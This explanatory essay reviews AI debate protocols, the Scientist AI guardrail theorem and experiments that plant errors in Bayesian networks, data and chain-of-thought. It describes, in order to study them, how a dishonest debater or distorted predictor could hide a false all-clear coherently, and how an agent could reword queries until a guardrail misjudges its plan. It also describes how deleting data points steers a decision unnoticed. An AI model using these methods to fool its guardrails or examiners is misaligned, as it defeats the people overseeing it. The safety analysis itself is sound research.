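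To win, an honest Alice needs a *stable* argument. An argument is stable with constant r if, however the errors are correlated, the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most r times the largest chance that any one sub-claim is wrong. (The mistaken 2025 definition used each sub-claim's probability given the others, while the corrected one uses its overall probability.) Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 sub-claims are true and that a majority is enough. To deny her conclusion, Bob has to doubt 17 of the 66. Even if he spreads his doubt evenly, the probability he gives each one drops to 49/66, or about 0.74. Whichever one Alice picks is then off by about 0.26, which is much harder to hide.

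Stability therefore affects how useful the protocol is, but not whether it is safe. In a debate with d levels, an honest Alice with a stable argument earns at least 1/r^(d+1) points on average, whatever Bob does. A dishonest Alice, whether or not her arguments are stable, earns at most that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small term that Bob can shrink by computing more.

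The theorem's guarantee against a dishonest Alice is an average over many questions, so she may still win on some of them. Bob's strategy also has to respond to Alice's, and the theorem's limit on his computation grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each level. With 99 sub-claims, that factor is about 10^89. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that q is small.

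### Objecting that a claim is too sensitive

Four of the same researchers removed several of these limits in October 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol with a guarantee for every question, in which honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does.

Alice again splits her claim into sub-claims, and this time she says which of them are true. Both sides have agreed on a rule for combining them, such as "all must hold" or "a majority must hold". Bob may object that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, and if a calculation confirms this, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice splits that one. At the end of the splitting, a human checks a single claim, and Alice loses if her answer is wrong.

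The calculation gives the *fractional block sensitivity* of the conclusion, which is the r in the definition of stability. Bob assigns each sub-claim a weight so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight across all the sub-claims that achieves this is r. If all 99 sub-claims must hold, a single error is enough, so each needs a weight of 1 and r is 99. If Alice says that 66 are true and a majority is enough, it takes 17 errors to reduce the number of true sub-claims to 49. Each of the 66 then needs a weight of only 1/17, and r is 66/17, or about 3.9. (Li, Xun and colleagues use rounder fractions and get 4.) The other 33 need no weight, because errors in those would only increase Alice's majority.

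Bob picks sub-claims with probability proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a set that overturns it, so their weights add up to at least 1, out of a total of r. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/r, even though he doesn't know which answers are wrong. Alice must then defend that answer with further sub-claims, and the same reasoning applies to those. After d levels, the probability that Bob has caught her is at least 1/r^d.

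Suppose a conclusion rests on three levels of claims, with 99 sub-claims under each claim, which makes 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. A rocket launch might depend on 99 systems, each with 99 units, each with 99 parts, and fail if any part fails. A medical conclusion might rest on the majority of 99 studies, with the soundness of each study decided by a majority of 99 considerations, and each consideration by a majority of 99 further claims. The table shows what it takes to overturn a conclusion if the same split occurs at every level.

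| Rule, and how many sub-claims Alice says are true | Errors needed to support each false claim | r | False bottom claims needed | Average runs until Bob catches one, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must hold, 99 of 99 | 1 | 99 | 1 | 970,299 |
| Majority, 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 125,000 |
| Majority, 60 of 99 | 11 | 5.5 | 1,331 | 162 |
| Majority, 66 of 99 | 17 | 3.9 | 4,913 | 59 |
| Majority, 99 of 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 125,000 | 8 |

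With r rounded to 4, the fourth row gives 4³ = 64 runs instead of 59. Each run needs one human check. An examiner needs about 175 runs for a 95% chance of catching the error, which is still very few for an argument with almost a million claims at the bottom.

### Why burial alone doesn't make an error harmless

A single false claim among 970,299 is very hard to find by sampling, whatever rule combines the claims. In the medical argument with 66 favourable studies, it is also harmless, because overturning the conclusion takes at least 4,913 false claims. In the rocket, one false claim is enough to destroy the launch. The first view of remoteness, that an error which escapes checks is too far away to matter, therefore holds for the studies but not for the rocket.

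When a conclusion is robust, only a widespread error can do harm, and widespread errors are easy to find. Even a small margin greatly shortens the search. Moving from 50 favourable studies to 60, with the same split at the lower levels, cuts it from 125,000 runs to 162.

A better search method wouldn't solve the problem in the rocket example, because Li, Xun and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for any examiner who can learn about the bottom claims only by asking the judge about them. The bound holds even if the examiner sees the entire tree of sub-claims and has help from an honest Bob. For any search method, there is a set of errors that overturns the conclusion but that m questions have at most an m/r^d chance of touching. To be right 95% of the time, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false, the examiner has to ask at least 0.9 × r^d questions, which is about 873,000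 for the rocket and 53 for the 66 studies.

The bound assumes that the bottom claims are all different questions. If all the parts of the rocket came down to one question about a shared supplier, a single check would settle the matter. The bound also applies to only one way of splitting up the conclusion, and another argument for the same conclusion may be far less sensitive. The claim that RSA-2048 is not prime is an extreme case, since the quick test doesn't search for factors.

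### The price of robustness

Even if all 970,299 parts of the rocket work, an engineer who truthfully says so will lose the debate, because Bob will object that the claim is too sensitive. Li, Xun and colleagues defend this by arguing that we should distrust any conclusion that rests on many fuzzy human judgments and would lose its support if one of them were wrong. That seems reasonable for a review of the medical literature, but the rocket is equally fragile whichever kind of argument the launch director prefers. As a partial solution, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and leaving only the fuzzier ones to debate.

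The same problem appears without a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study how one untrusted AI system can prove to a much weaker checker that it has correctly carried out a long computation that relies on many human judgments. If the result would change only when more than 1% of these judgments were wrong, 300 random checks would expose a false result about 95% of the time, whether the computation used ten thousand judgments or ten million. (Chen and colleagues add cryptographic steps to stop the system from changing its record of the judgments midway.) But if the result depends on every judgment, the checker has to check them all. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient method of this kind can cover every computation.

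Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but it can make a concentrated error harder to find. Suppose 99 claims must all hold, and nine people judge each one by majority vote. It now takes five wrong answers instead of one to get a false claim through, but there are 891 answers to search instead of 99, so r rises from 99 to 891/5, or about 178. If the nine people share a misconception, five of them could easily make the same mistake.

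### How much the theorems help

Researchers disagree about this, and most of the public argument took place in 2025, in comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the protocol written before the correction. Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it shouldn't much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Requiring stability rules out any argument in which errors can build up, including proofs that need every step to be correct. She also didn't think the protocol solved the examples from her own debates.

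Jacob Pfau, another commenter, thought this should significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem, because obfuscation now threatens only the honest debater's ability to win with a true argument. Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem that way. A judge can avoid false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but that means ignoring many true arguments too.

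Much depends on how many true conclusions have a robust argument. In the 2025 summary, Brown-Cohen and Irving say that a conclusion has one if enough independent evidence supports its basic claims. They leave open how often we can find such evidence. Barnes thinks counterexamples are easy to find, though they may be rare. She cites Christiano's case of a model that learns to translate without translated examples. The model may identify a correct translation but have no compact argument for it that a human could follow.

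A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* is more hopeful. To obfuscate an argument, a debater has to spread the chance of error over many claims, and the commenter suspects that this is often difficult. Even in the translation case, it might be hard to construct a lie that doesn't soon contradict itself. This is close to the first view of remoteness, but it is still a conjecture.

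Bob may also be unable to keep up with Alice. Irving acknowledged in the 2025 discussion that Bob has to know what Alice knows, and that a much stronger Alice could steer the argument toward points he can't follow. Chen and colleagues object to debate partly because it assumes equally able debaters. Under the October 2026 protocol, Bob only has to understand how the sub-claims combine and doesn't have to judge whether they are true. But the protocol can't help if the judge is consistently wrong about the claims at the bottom.

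### From debates to predictors

None of these theorems is about a predictor like the one in the Scientist AI, so applying them to it is an inference. Some parts of that inference are more likely to hold than others.

The counting argument is the part of the proofs that best carries over from dishonest debaters to accidental errors in training. In both cases, a false conclusion needs enough false claims to support it. If one of the rocket's 970,299 parts is faulty, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one, an examiner who checks a thousand has about a 0.1% chance of finding it, even if nobody is trying to hide it.

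In a debate, a human checks the claims at the bottom. It is less clear who would check them for a predictor, whose intermediate statements may be about hidden causes or future events, which nobody can check. If the examiner has to ask the predictor about those as well, the debate only tests coherence, and a predictor whose answers are wrong but consistent with each other will pass.

The examiner also needs a list of sub-claims and a rule for combining them. The Explainer could propose the sub-claims, but the theorem of Li, Xun and colleagues covers rules that combine yes-or-no answers into a single yes or no, whereas the Scientist AI averages over probabilities. When the predictor answers in one fast pass, there are no intermediate statements to sample.

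However, the lower bound may be too pessimistic for a predictor. It treats the source of the answers at the bottom as a black box that the examiner can only question. Developers can look inside a trained model, and they may know of regularities among its answers that let them test many answers at once, much as Gaussian elimination exposes contradictions that other methods miss. Li, Xun and colleagues say that any further progress will require relaxing the black-box assumption, but they have human judges in mind, whose workings are much harder to inspect.

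The examples with Bob also suggest how much error a predictor would have to add to hide a danger. Suppose an attack works only if all 99 of its steps succeed, and the posterior gives each step, and therefore the attack, a probability of 1. The predictor can give the attack a probability of 0 and stay coherent by giving each step 98/99, as if exactly one of them were bound to fail. Apart from the error in the conclusion, this adds only about 0.01 to the total squared error. Suppose instead that the posterior is certain of 66 out of 99 warning signs, and that a majority of them is enough to establish the danger. To give the danger a probability of 0 coherently, the predictor has to lower the 66 probabilities to an average of 0.74 or less, which adds at least 4.4. The added error is over 400 times as large in this more robust case, where finding the error also takes far less searching.

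The attack with 99 steps is consistent with the view of Bengio and colleagues that a false all-clear built from explicit steps must incur some penalty, but the penalty is very small.

Questions with a context can increase the added error. If the examiner asks whether the last step would succeed given that the other 98 already have, a predictor that predicts exactly one failure has to answer 0, although the posterior is 1. The predictor can avoid this large error by lowering every such answer slightly. If it gives each step a probability of 0.955 given that all the earlier ones have succeeded, it gives the whole attack only a 1% chance of success. The added squared error is then about 0.2, which is 20 times as much as before but still small next to 4.4.

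Finally, a conclusion can be correct even when the answers behind it are distorted. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse an earlier protocol in which a debater reports a probability for each step of a computation. If the opponent disputes a report, the judge rejects it only when it seems to be off by more than a set tolerance, 1/600 in a typical case. A debater can report probabilities that are slightly too high or too low, within that tolerance, and still win with the right answer. Over many rounds, the judge can learn something from the pattern of these errors about an unrelated matter that the debater wants to influence, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose comparing reports across several rounds, which limits persistent bias but gives the judge more work. Someone using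 a predictor runs a similar risk when they base a decision on an answer that was only a minor step towards a different conclusion.

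## The argument that serious harm needs many coordinated errors

The theorems about debate concern the claims behind a single conclusion, while Bengio and colleagues consider all of a predictor's answers together. They argue that serious harm would take many errors that happen to work together, and that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that makes them all. If they are right, most distortions are harmless whether or not anyone can find them.

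### From a harm to a bound

The designers of a system first choose a *harmful event*, H, and describe it in ordinary language. One example in the paper is the system reducing people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down.

They then compare using the predictor to release every answer that the guardrail lets through with never answering. A predictor is *dangerous* if releasing those answers raises the log-odds of H, relative to never answering, by more than A_safe, a limit the designers have chosen. The probabilities come from the posterior, so a predictor can't pass by underestimating its own effects. Suppose the posterior probability of H is one in a million if the system stays silent, and A_safe is 0.7, which is about a doubling of the odds. A predictor is then dangerous if using it raises the probability of H to more than about two in a million.

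The theorem compares predictors that have a similar training loss. If developers created a vast number of networks with random weights and sorted them into piles by loss (0.10 to 0.11, 0.11 to 0.12, and so on), some share of each pile would be dangerous. *R_shell* is the largest of these shares. Training makes some networks in a pile more likely than others, and *C_bad* is a limit on how many times larger it can make the dangerous share of any pile. According to the theorem, the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell at every step.

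If in each pile at most one network in a trillion is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, then after training at most one in a billion is dangerous in each pile. The overall probability of a dangerous network is an average over the piles, so it is also at most one in a billion.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this is simple algebra once we accept a limit on C_bad. The theorem requires only that C_bad is finite, but the bound is useful only if the product is far below 1. So the argument depends on whether the two numbers are small, and in practice nobody can compute either directly.

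### Why the two numbers might be small

The paper illustrates R_shell with a predictor that screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. H is severe harm to users who were initially healthy. Suppose this harm requires the predictor to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of the predictors in a pile make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

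Bengio (2025) used a smaller version of this example in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) If only one move in 100 is good at each turn of a game of Go, and winning takes about 100 good moves, a player who moves at random wins with probability 10^−200.

Bengio and colleagues warn that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the actual share of dangerous predictors, however their errors are correlated. The figure of 10^−20,000 is what R_shell would be if the errors were independent, and isn't an estimate for any real system.

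C_bad depends on whether training favours the dangerous networks over others that are equally accurate. The theorem compares networks with the same loss, so it doesn't count the improvement in accuracy that comes from training, even though training regularly produces networks that would almost never arise by chance, such as ones that play Go well. Bengio and colleagues argue that training could favour the dangerous networks only by accident, because nothing in the training signal depends on what happens after someone uses an answer.

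The paper expresses this independence as a symmetry. If two sets of future outcomes are interchangeable under the system's starting assumptions, swapping them must not affect training. In a toy example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the announced forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor that treats up and down alike can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it towards −5 just as strongly. It could still steer the number towards zero. The paper requires the training process, not the predictor, to have this symmetry, and acknowledges that the symmetry is hard to test from outside.

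Accidents could still make harm more likely. For instance, dangerous networks might have unusual gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust a network's weights. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of the resulting increase in probability to be at most proportional to the number of independent errors the harm requires. They don't give the constant of proportionality, which matters a great deal. In the chatbot example, a tenfold increase per required error would leave a probability of 10^−10,000, but a hundredfold increase per error would cancel the protection completely.

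The paper does not discuss buried inconsistencies, so applying its argument to them is an inference, as are the calculations below that test it.

### Harms that need only a few errors

Bengio and colleagues restrict the argument to harms that need many wrong guardrail answers or very large errors. LawZero (2026) likewise said, when it announced the paper, that the argument doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes.

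The result of the chatbot calculation depends heavily on this restriction. The table keeps the 1% chance of each error and the assumption of independence, but changes the number of errors the harm requires and allows each required error to occur in several places. For example, if a wrong answer about any of 100 drugs could kill a patient, the harm requires one error and there are 100 chances to make it.

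| Errors required | 1 chance at each | 10 chances at each | 100 chances at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.09% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 10^−20,000 | 10^−10,195 | 10^−1,979 |

A harm that requires 10,000 independent errors remains practically impossible even with 100 chances at each, but the theorem provides little or no assurance against a harm that requires only one. Because the limit has to hold before training starts, C_bad can't be below 1, and the bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor therefore can't be lower than the figures in the first row.

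Large errors are less likely than small ones, but requiring one large error protects against harm much less than requiring many errors. Suppose a predictor's errors in log-odds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Reporting a 30% risk as 1% or less requires an error of at least 3.7, which happens on about one query in 11,000. If such an error on any one of 1,000 independent queries could lead to the harm, about 8.5% of predictors would make at least one.

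### One false statement behind many answers

The 10,000 errors in the chatbot example may also have a common cause. Suppose the guardrail's estimates all depend on the statement "losing contact with friends makes depression worse". The posterior probability of this statement is 0.95, but the predictor gives it 0.02. The chatbot gradually draws its users away from their friends, and every critical reply looks safe to the guardrail because of this one error. If one predictor in a billion has this distortion, then at least one in a billion is dangerous, which is 10^19,991 times the figure of 10^−20,000.

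The paper defines the *harm coordination dimension*, m_H, as the effective number of independent errors that a harm requires. In this example it is 1, although 10,000 answers are wrong.

An appendix shows how the rarity of dangerous predictors depends on the number of independent ways predictors can differ. The simplest version represents a predictor's errors as a point on a sphere with one dimension for each independent way of being wrong. Suppose 1% of the dimensions are relevant to the harm, so an average predictor has 1% of its squared error in them, and suppose the harm requires 2%. With a million dimensions, the formula limits the share of dangerous predictors to about 10^−850. With a thousand dimensions and the same percentages, the limit is 14%.

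Bengio and colleagues take the number of dimensions to be roughly the number of possible queries, which is astronomically large. But a neural network answers all queries with the same weights, so many of its answers have to change together, and the effective number of dimensions could be far smaller. Bengio and colleagues allow for this, and warn that the protection can collapse if the harmful errors lie along *flat directions*, which are ways of changing a predictor that hardly affect its loss. The theorem cannot establish whether they do in real networks.

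A predictor can even be dangerous without any particular false belief about the harm. Suppose it answers 50% to everything. It then gives the same probability of harm whether the system releases an answer or withholds it, so the guardrail detects no increase and releases everything. If the chatbot tends to harm users when nothing stops it, this predictor lets the harm through without any coordination among its errors. Bengio and colleagues suggest that starting with answers near 50% should help, because few of the initial predictors will then put a harm below a low limit. That works if the guardrail checks a single probability, but not for the comparison they define between releasing and withholding an answer.

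Since most untrained networks would behave this way, R_shell could be close to 1 for such a harm, which would make the main theorem useless. A refined version in the appendix largely avoids the problem by weighting each pile by the probability that training has reached it, so the piles near the start stop mattering once the loss has fallen. A predictor that answers 50% to everything is also very easy to notice.

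The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the statement about friends and depression, because an examiner can check any of its many consequences. Medical studies, clinical records and personal accounts all bear on it, and most are only a step or two away, so the chain that would expose it should be short. If the predictor works through the Explainer, the statement should also appear repeatedly in the explanations, where a person could check it once for all 10,000 answers.

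The training loss would also reflect the error. The paper requires training to give safety queries at least a minimum share of the total weight. Suppose that share is 10%, spread evenly over a billion queries, and that answering 1% where the posterior is 30% adds 0.78 to the logarithmic loss on a query. A shared distortion that has this effect on 1% of the safety queries adds about 0.0008 to the total loss, while the same error on a single query adds less than a ten-billionth. The shared distortion adds ten million times as much to the loss, which makes it a good candidate for early correction.

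A shared statement is harder to correct if many guardrail answers depend on it but little else does. Statements about how people react to the system's answers may be like this. Every guardrail estimate depends on what people will do with a released answer, and no direct records of that exist before the system is in use. Bengio and colleagues propose adding the results of small experiments in which a prediction affects the outcome, and assume that the causes at work in the future will be the same as those behind past data. This may be enough if people react to the predictor much as they did to earlier forecasts and expert advice. But if they come to trust it far more, one false assumption about their reactions could shift every estimate in the same direction.

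### Confident answers to rare queries

The paper's accuracy argument includes a guarantee against overconfidence, called *epistemic caution*. A predictor fails at the 2% level if it answers below 1% when the posterior is above 2%, or above 99% when the posterior is below 98%. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of queries with such failures falls to zero as training continues. The proof relies mainly on the assumption that, in the long run, errors of any given size become rare among the queries people actually ask.

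A system that answers ten million queries a day and fails on one in a million gives ten overconfident answers daily. The guarantee doesn't account for how much harm a wrong answer could do, so all ten could concern the same toxin. Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberately misleading queries from their analysis. An AI agent that wants its plan approved could try many wordings until it finds one that the guardrail misjudges, and a query that is rare in ordinary use would then come up while the guardrail is evaluating the plan. In his talk, Bengio said that developers would need to design agents not to exploit the guardrail this way.

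The required weight on safety queries gives some protection, mainly against common failures. If the total extra loss has fallen to 0.0001 and safety queries carry 10% of the weight, their average extra loss is at most 0.001. Errors as bad as reporting 30% as 1% can then affect at most about one in 780 safety queries, weighted as in training. Without any assumption about how rare dangerous predictors are, this rules out harms that require more errors than that, but not a harm that requires only one.

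The paper's other replies are wide margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. Neither helps much with an overconfident answer, which can be far off without looking uncertain. For example, a guardrail might withhold answers when the estimated risk reaches 1%, to be safe against a true risk of 2%. It will still release an answer if the predictor estimates the risk at 0.01% when the posterior is 30%.

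Bengio and colleagues offer a way to look for hidden uncertainty. Besides estimating the probability of harm, the system can estimate the probability of a statement about that estimate, such as "the posterior probability of harm lies between 0% and 2%." This statement is either true or false, even though the harm is uncertain, and a predictor with enough computing power could work out which. If the predictor puts the probability of harm at 0.01% but gives the statement a probability of only 60%, the system has a reason to withhold the answer. The check takes only two queries, but the same network answers both and may be wrong about both for the same reason.

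A separate program that estimates the predictor's error would be better, and the paper lists one as future work. *AI Safety* (2026), which treats the Scientist AI as one part of a wider safety system, suggests adding varied and partly independent controls alongside the predictor. These would help most with rare queries, since a control trained on different data is less likely to get the same ones wrong.

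### Small permitted risks that add up

Even a perfect predictor can let harm through if the guardrail judges each answer separately. Suppose the guardrail withholds an answer only when releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than 0.01. The system could then release 1,000 honest answers that each raise the log-odds by exactly 0.01. Together they raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a risk of one in a million into a risk of about 2%.

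Bengio and colleagues address this problem with a separate condition. An ideal guardrail that uses the posterior itself must keep the total increase over the whole deployment within A_safe. The theorem doesn't prove that this condition holds, so developers have to check or assume it for each harm and each system. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing the total allowance among a limited number of releases, or tracking the risk already taken.

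A strict allowance lets smaller distortions affect decisions. If 1,000 answers together may at most double the odds of harm, each may raise the log-odds by only 0.0007. For a risk of one in a million, the predictor would have to distinguish 1.0000 in a million from 1.0007 in a million. An error of a tenth of a percent in the odds, which hardly any coherence test would detect, could then determine whether the system releases an answer. As with the vaccine seal, such errors matter most when they all go in the same direction, which they may do if they come from one slightly distorted statement.

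Separate answers can also combine to do more harm than the sum of their individual effects. One person might ask for the first half of a recipe for a toxin, and another for the second half. Each half looks harmless unless the guardrail takes the other into account. In the paper, the guardrail can optionally consider earlier queries.

### How anyone could test the premises

The theorem seems to have drawn no detailed published criticism. An earlier critique of the general design, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that an accurate answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include steps for building a dangerous AI agent, and that a system that never acts can't learn what causes what. The first problem involves no distortion, and the guardrail would have to catch it. The second, if real, would make the posterior less informative, and the theorem uses the posterior to measure danger.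 A commenter replied that such a system could still make useful assumptions, such as that causes generally come before their effects. Neither objection bears on how rare dangerous predictors are.

Bengio and colleagues suggest how researchers could test their claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in a group would put the claim in doubt, but finding none would prove much less. If 300 independently trained predictors all turned out to be safe, the researchers could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% are dangerous. That result could not establish a rate as low as one in a billion, let alone 10^−20,000.

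R_shell is even harder to measure, because it refers to networks with random weights, which almost never have a low loss. The paper points to methods from statistical physics for estimating how often very rare states occur. For C_bad, it proposes checking whether gradients and other quantities available during training predict which of several equally accurate networks are dangerous. If they do, training might be favouring the dangerous ones by accident.

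Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can rely on a simpler result in the paper. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior. The result still requires the condition on whole deployments. It also doesn't establish how much training is enough, and every distortion that matters to a decision arises before the predictor reaches that limit.

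Nobody has yet published measurements of either number for a trained Scientist AI. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to CAD $300 million from Canada and Germany to develop the design. The money could pay for predictors large enough to test.

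## Experiments that plant errors and watch the final answer

Researchers have planted errors in systems that reason in steps and recorded how the final answer changed. The oldest of these experiments used networks for medical diagnosis.

### Random noise in medical networks

Medical Bayesian networks, often called belief networks in the 1990s, need many probabilities that experts can usually estimate only roughly. In *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) tested how much this matters for diagnosing liver and bile diseases. They found that even large random errors in the probabilities made the diagnoses only modestly worse.

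In *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (2013, first presented in 1996), Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues added errors to three networks, which had 42, 146 and 245 variables and covered two, three and four diseases. Each network contains three kinds of probability: that a disease is present before any evidence, that the disease causes a particular finding, and that the finding appears for some other reason. They added bell-curve noise to the log-odds of one kind at a time. At the mildest of three noise levels, an error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by 10, which turns a probability of 0.80 into 0.98 or 0.29. The factor is 100 at the next level and 1,000 at the highest.

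They made ten random versions for each combination of network, kind of number and noise level, and ran 291,200 diagnoses. Because they had simulated the patients, they knew who had which disease, and they scored each network by the average probability it gave to the true diagnosis. Without noise, and with every test result available, the average was 0.978. Noise usually lowered the score only slightly, but the highest level lowered it sharply for two of the three kinds of number.

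Random noise in the inputs produced partly systematic errors in the diagnoses. Noise in the link from disease to finding made the findings weaker evidence on average, so the networks gave lower probabilities to diseases that were present. Noise in the probability of other causes made the findings stronger evidence, so the networks gave higher probabilities to diseases that were absent.

Henrion and colleagues offer two reasons for the small overall effect. Many correct answers were close to 0 or 1, so they barely moved. Their score was also an average, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. They add that decisions should be at least as robust as diagnoses, but one of their examples suggests otherwise.

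Suppose 70% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. One program always gives these patients a probability of 0.70. A second gives a random half of them 1.00 and the other half 0.40. Both programs assign the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.58, so they get the same score. If a doctor treats anyone whose probability is above 0.50, the first program leads the doctor to treat everyone, while the second leaves 50 of every 100 patients untreated, including 35 who have the disease.

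### What the average concealed

Kipersztok and Wang (2001) raised a similar objection in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*. They proposed tracking the ranking of the most probable causes instead of the average probability of the true cause. In preliminary tests on three networks for diagnosing faults in aircraft systems, some networks were more sensitive to errors than people had believed.

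Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024) repeated the 1996 experiment in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*. They used Hepar II, a network of 70 variables for liver diseases, and the records of 699 real patients. The average probability of the correct diagnosis rose as they added noise. But the noise also changed how the diseases ranked for individual patients, and often a different disease became the most probable.

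They then counted correct diagnoses in eight medical networks. Noise reduced accuracy in every network, although errors that typically changed the odds by a factor of less than about 1.6 made little difference. So the 1996 result still holds for small random errors, but it partly reflects the scoring method Henrion and colleagues used.

Oniśko and Druzdzel also tested whether distance from the diagnosis matters. In four of the networks, they compared noise in the variables closest to the disease with noise everywhere else. The nearby noise usually did more harm, as we would expect if errors fade as they pass through noisy links. The exceptions included a heart network in which only three variables counted as close.

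The direction of the errors also mattered. Errors that made probabilities more extreme did the least damage, and errors that pulled them towards an even split did the most. Exaggerating the probabilities tends not to change which disease a doctor picks as the most probable, but it can make a guardrail with a risk limit fail. If a predictor reports a 3% risk as 0.5%, "no harm" is still the more probable outcome, but a risk that is over a 1% limit appears to be under it.

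### Errors aimed at one answer

Random errors seldom all push against the same decision. *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, by van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues, shows how much the direction of an error can matter, using an invented network about cancer patients. For a patient with raised blood calcium who is not in a coma, the network gives a 0.125 probability of a brain tumour. This depends partly on the probability that a patient with raised calcium but no tumour falls into a coma, which is set at 0.80. Raising that number by 0.15 raises the probability of a tumour to 0.36, while lowering it by 0.15 reduces the probability only to 0.08. Van der Gaag and colleagues point out that an experiment with random noise shows how widely an answer can vary but not which combination of errors moves it.

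*On the Robustness of Most Probable Explanations* (2012) describes a program that searches for the errors that matter. In a small network about a car's battery, ignition and engine, it found nine single changes that would each alter the most probable explanation of the evidence. One was to lower the probability that the engine works, given a good battery and ignition, from 0.97 to 0.91, which divides the odds by 3.2. In log-odds, that change is half the size of a typical error at the mildest noise level used in 1996.

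Chan and Darwiche's ceiling limits the effect of a single change like this. But *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012) notes that changing several numbers together may produce the desired answer while disturbing the rest of the network less. An examiner would then have to rule out every combination of small errors. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) shows that deciding whether limited errors can push an answer past a threshold is computationally hard in general, and gives a practical method for networks that form simple trees.

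An attacker can also tamper with the network's data instead of the network itself. In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) used a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 Minnesota homes. An imagined regulator uses the survey to predict the radon level in a new home in Lake County, and orders repairs if the expected health cost is higher than the repair cost of 2,000. By deleting seven well-chosen homes from the survey, an attacker lowers the expected health cost from 2,188 to 1,976, so the regulator no longer orders repairs.

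All seven homes are in other counties. They affect the answer because the statistical model uses data from each county to improve its estimates for the others, on the assumption that counties have something in common. No coherence test would reveal the attack, since exact reasoning from the remaining 912 homes gives coherent answers, so the regulator would have to notice that the data were incomplete. However, Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the decision there was close, and they gave the attacker full knowledge of the data, the model and the costs.

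In a second case, deleting 20 of 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse nearly eliminated the evidence that frequently flooded sites contain more zinc. Deleting instead the 20 samples that individually gave the strongest support for the link weakened the evidence much less, so the first 20 were not simply the obvious outliers.

A third experiment comes close to measuring the difficulty of hiding an error. Naveiro and colleagues simulated 200 observations of a quantity that depends on two closely correlated factors. The attacker could make up to 100 changes, each deleting or duplicating an observation, and was trying to move the estimated effect of the first factor from about 2 to 0.

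| Attacker's aim | Effect of first factor | Effect of second factor |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | about 2 | about −0.8 |
| Move the first effect only | about 0 | about 0.7 |
| Move the first effect and keep everything else the same | about 0.5 | about −0.6 |

When the attacker ignored side effects, the first estimate reached its target of zero, but the second changed sign, and anyone who knew roughly what it should be might have noticed. When the attacker tried to avoid side effects, the first estimate stopped well short of zero. This supports the view that a distortion is hard to hide when other answers depend on it. But when Naveiro and colleagues reduced the correlation between the factors from 0.8 to 0.2, the difference between the two attacks disappeared, because the estimates were now so weakly connected that the attacker could change one without affecting the other.

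### Mistakes in a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can plant errors there too. The method goes back to Lanham and colleagues (2023), who tested models by cutting the reasoning short and by adding mistakes to it. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) adapts these tests to examine AI judges.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine open reasoning models on problems in mathematics, science and logic that all nine had solved. The researchers interrupted each model's reasoning at one of five points, changed it in one of seven ways, and had the model continue from there eight times. They called the model robust on a problem if at least five of the eight answers were right.

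Most models nearly always passed, whether the change was a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. Larger models generally did better. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps interspersed with their own reasoning. The strongest model passed on 97% of problems when it took over the weakest model's disturbed reasoning, while the weakest passed on only 67% when it took over the strongest model's.

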